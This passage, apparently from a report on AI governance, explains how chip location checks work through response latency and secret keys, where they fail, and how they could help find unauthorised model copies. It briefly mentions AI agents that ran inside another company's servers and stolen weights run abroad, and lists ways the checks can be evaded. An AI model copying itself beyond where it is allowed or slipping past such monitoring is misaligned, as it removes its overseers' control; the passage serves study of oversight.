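If the chip answers after eight milliseconds, it is within about 800 kilometres of the server. Network delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nobody can speed up the signal in the cable to make it seem closer. Servers in several places can narrow the area further. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another machine, and it doesn't work on older chips that lack the feature.

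A successful check shows roughly where a chip is, but not which model it is running, how many instances there are or what they are doing. OpenAI's July agents ran on the company's own chips, so the chips would have passed every check while the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. Chips would also pass if a customer rented them in an approved data centre and ran stolen weights on them from another country.

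Location checks could still help with part of the inventory problem. A developer or regulator could compare the chips that respond from a data centre with those the owner has declared, much as a developer can compare a cloud provider's bill with its own register. Large models need many advanced chips, so this could narrow the search for a big unauthorised copy. It wouldn't help find a small model on a television box, which doesn't need such chips.
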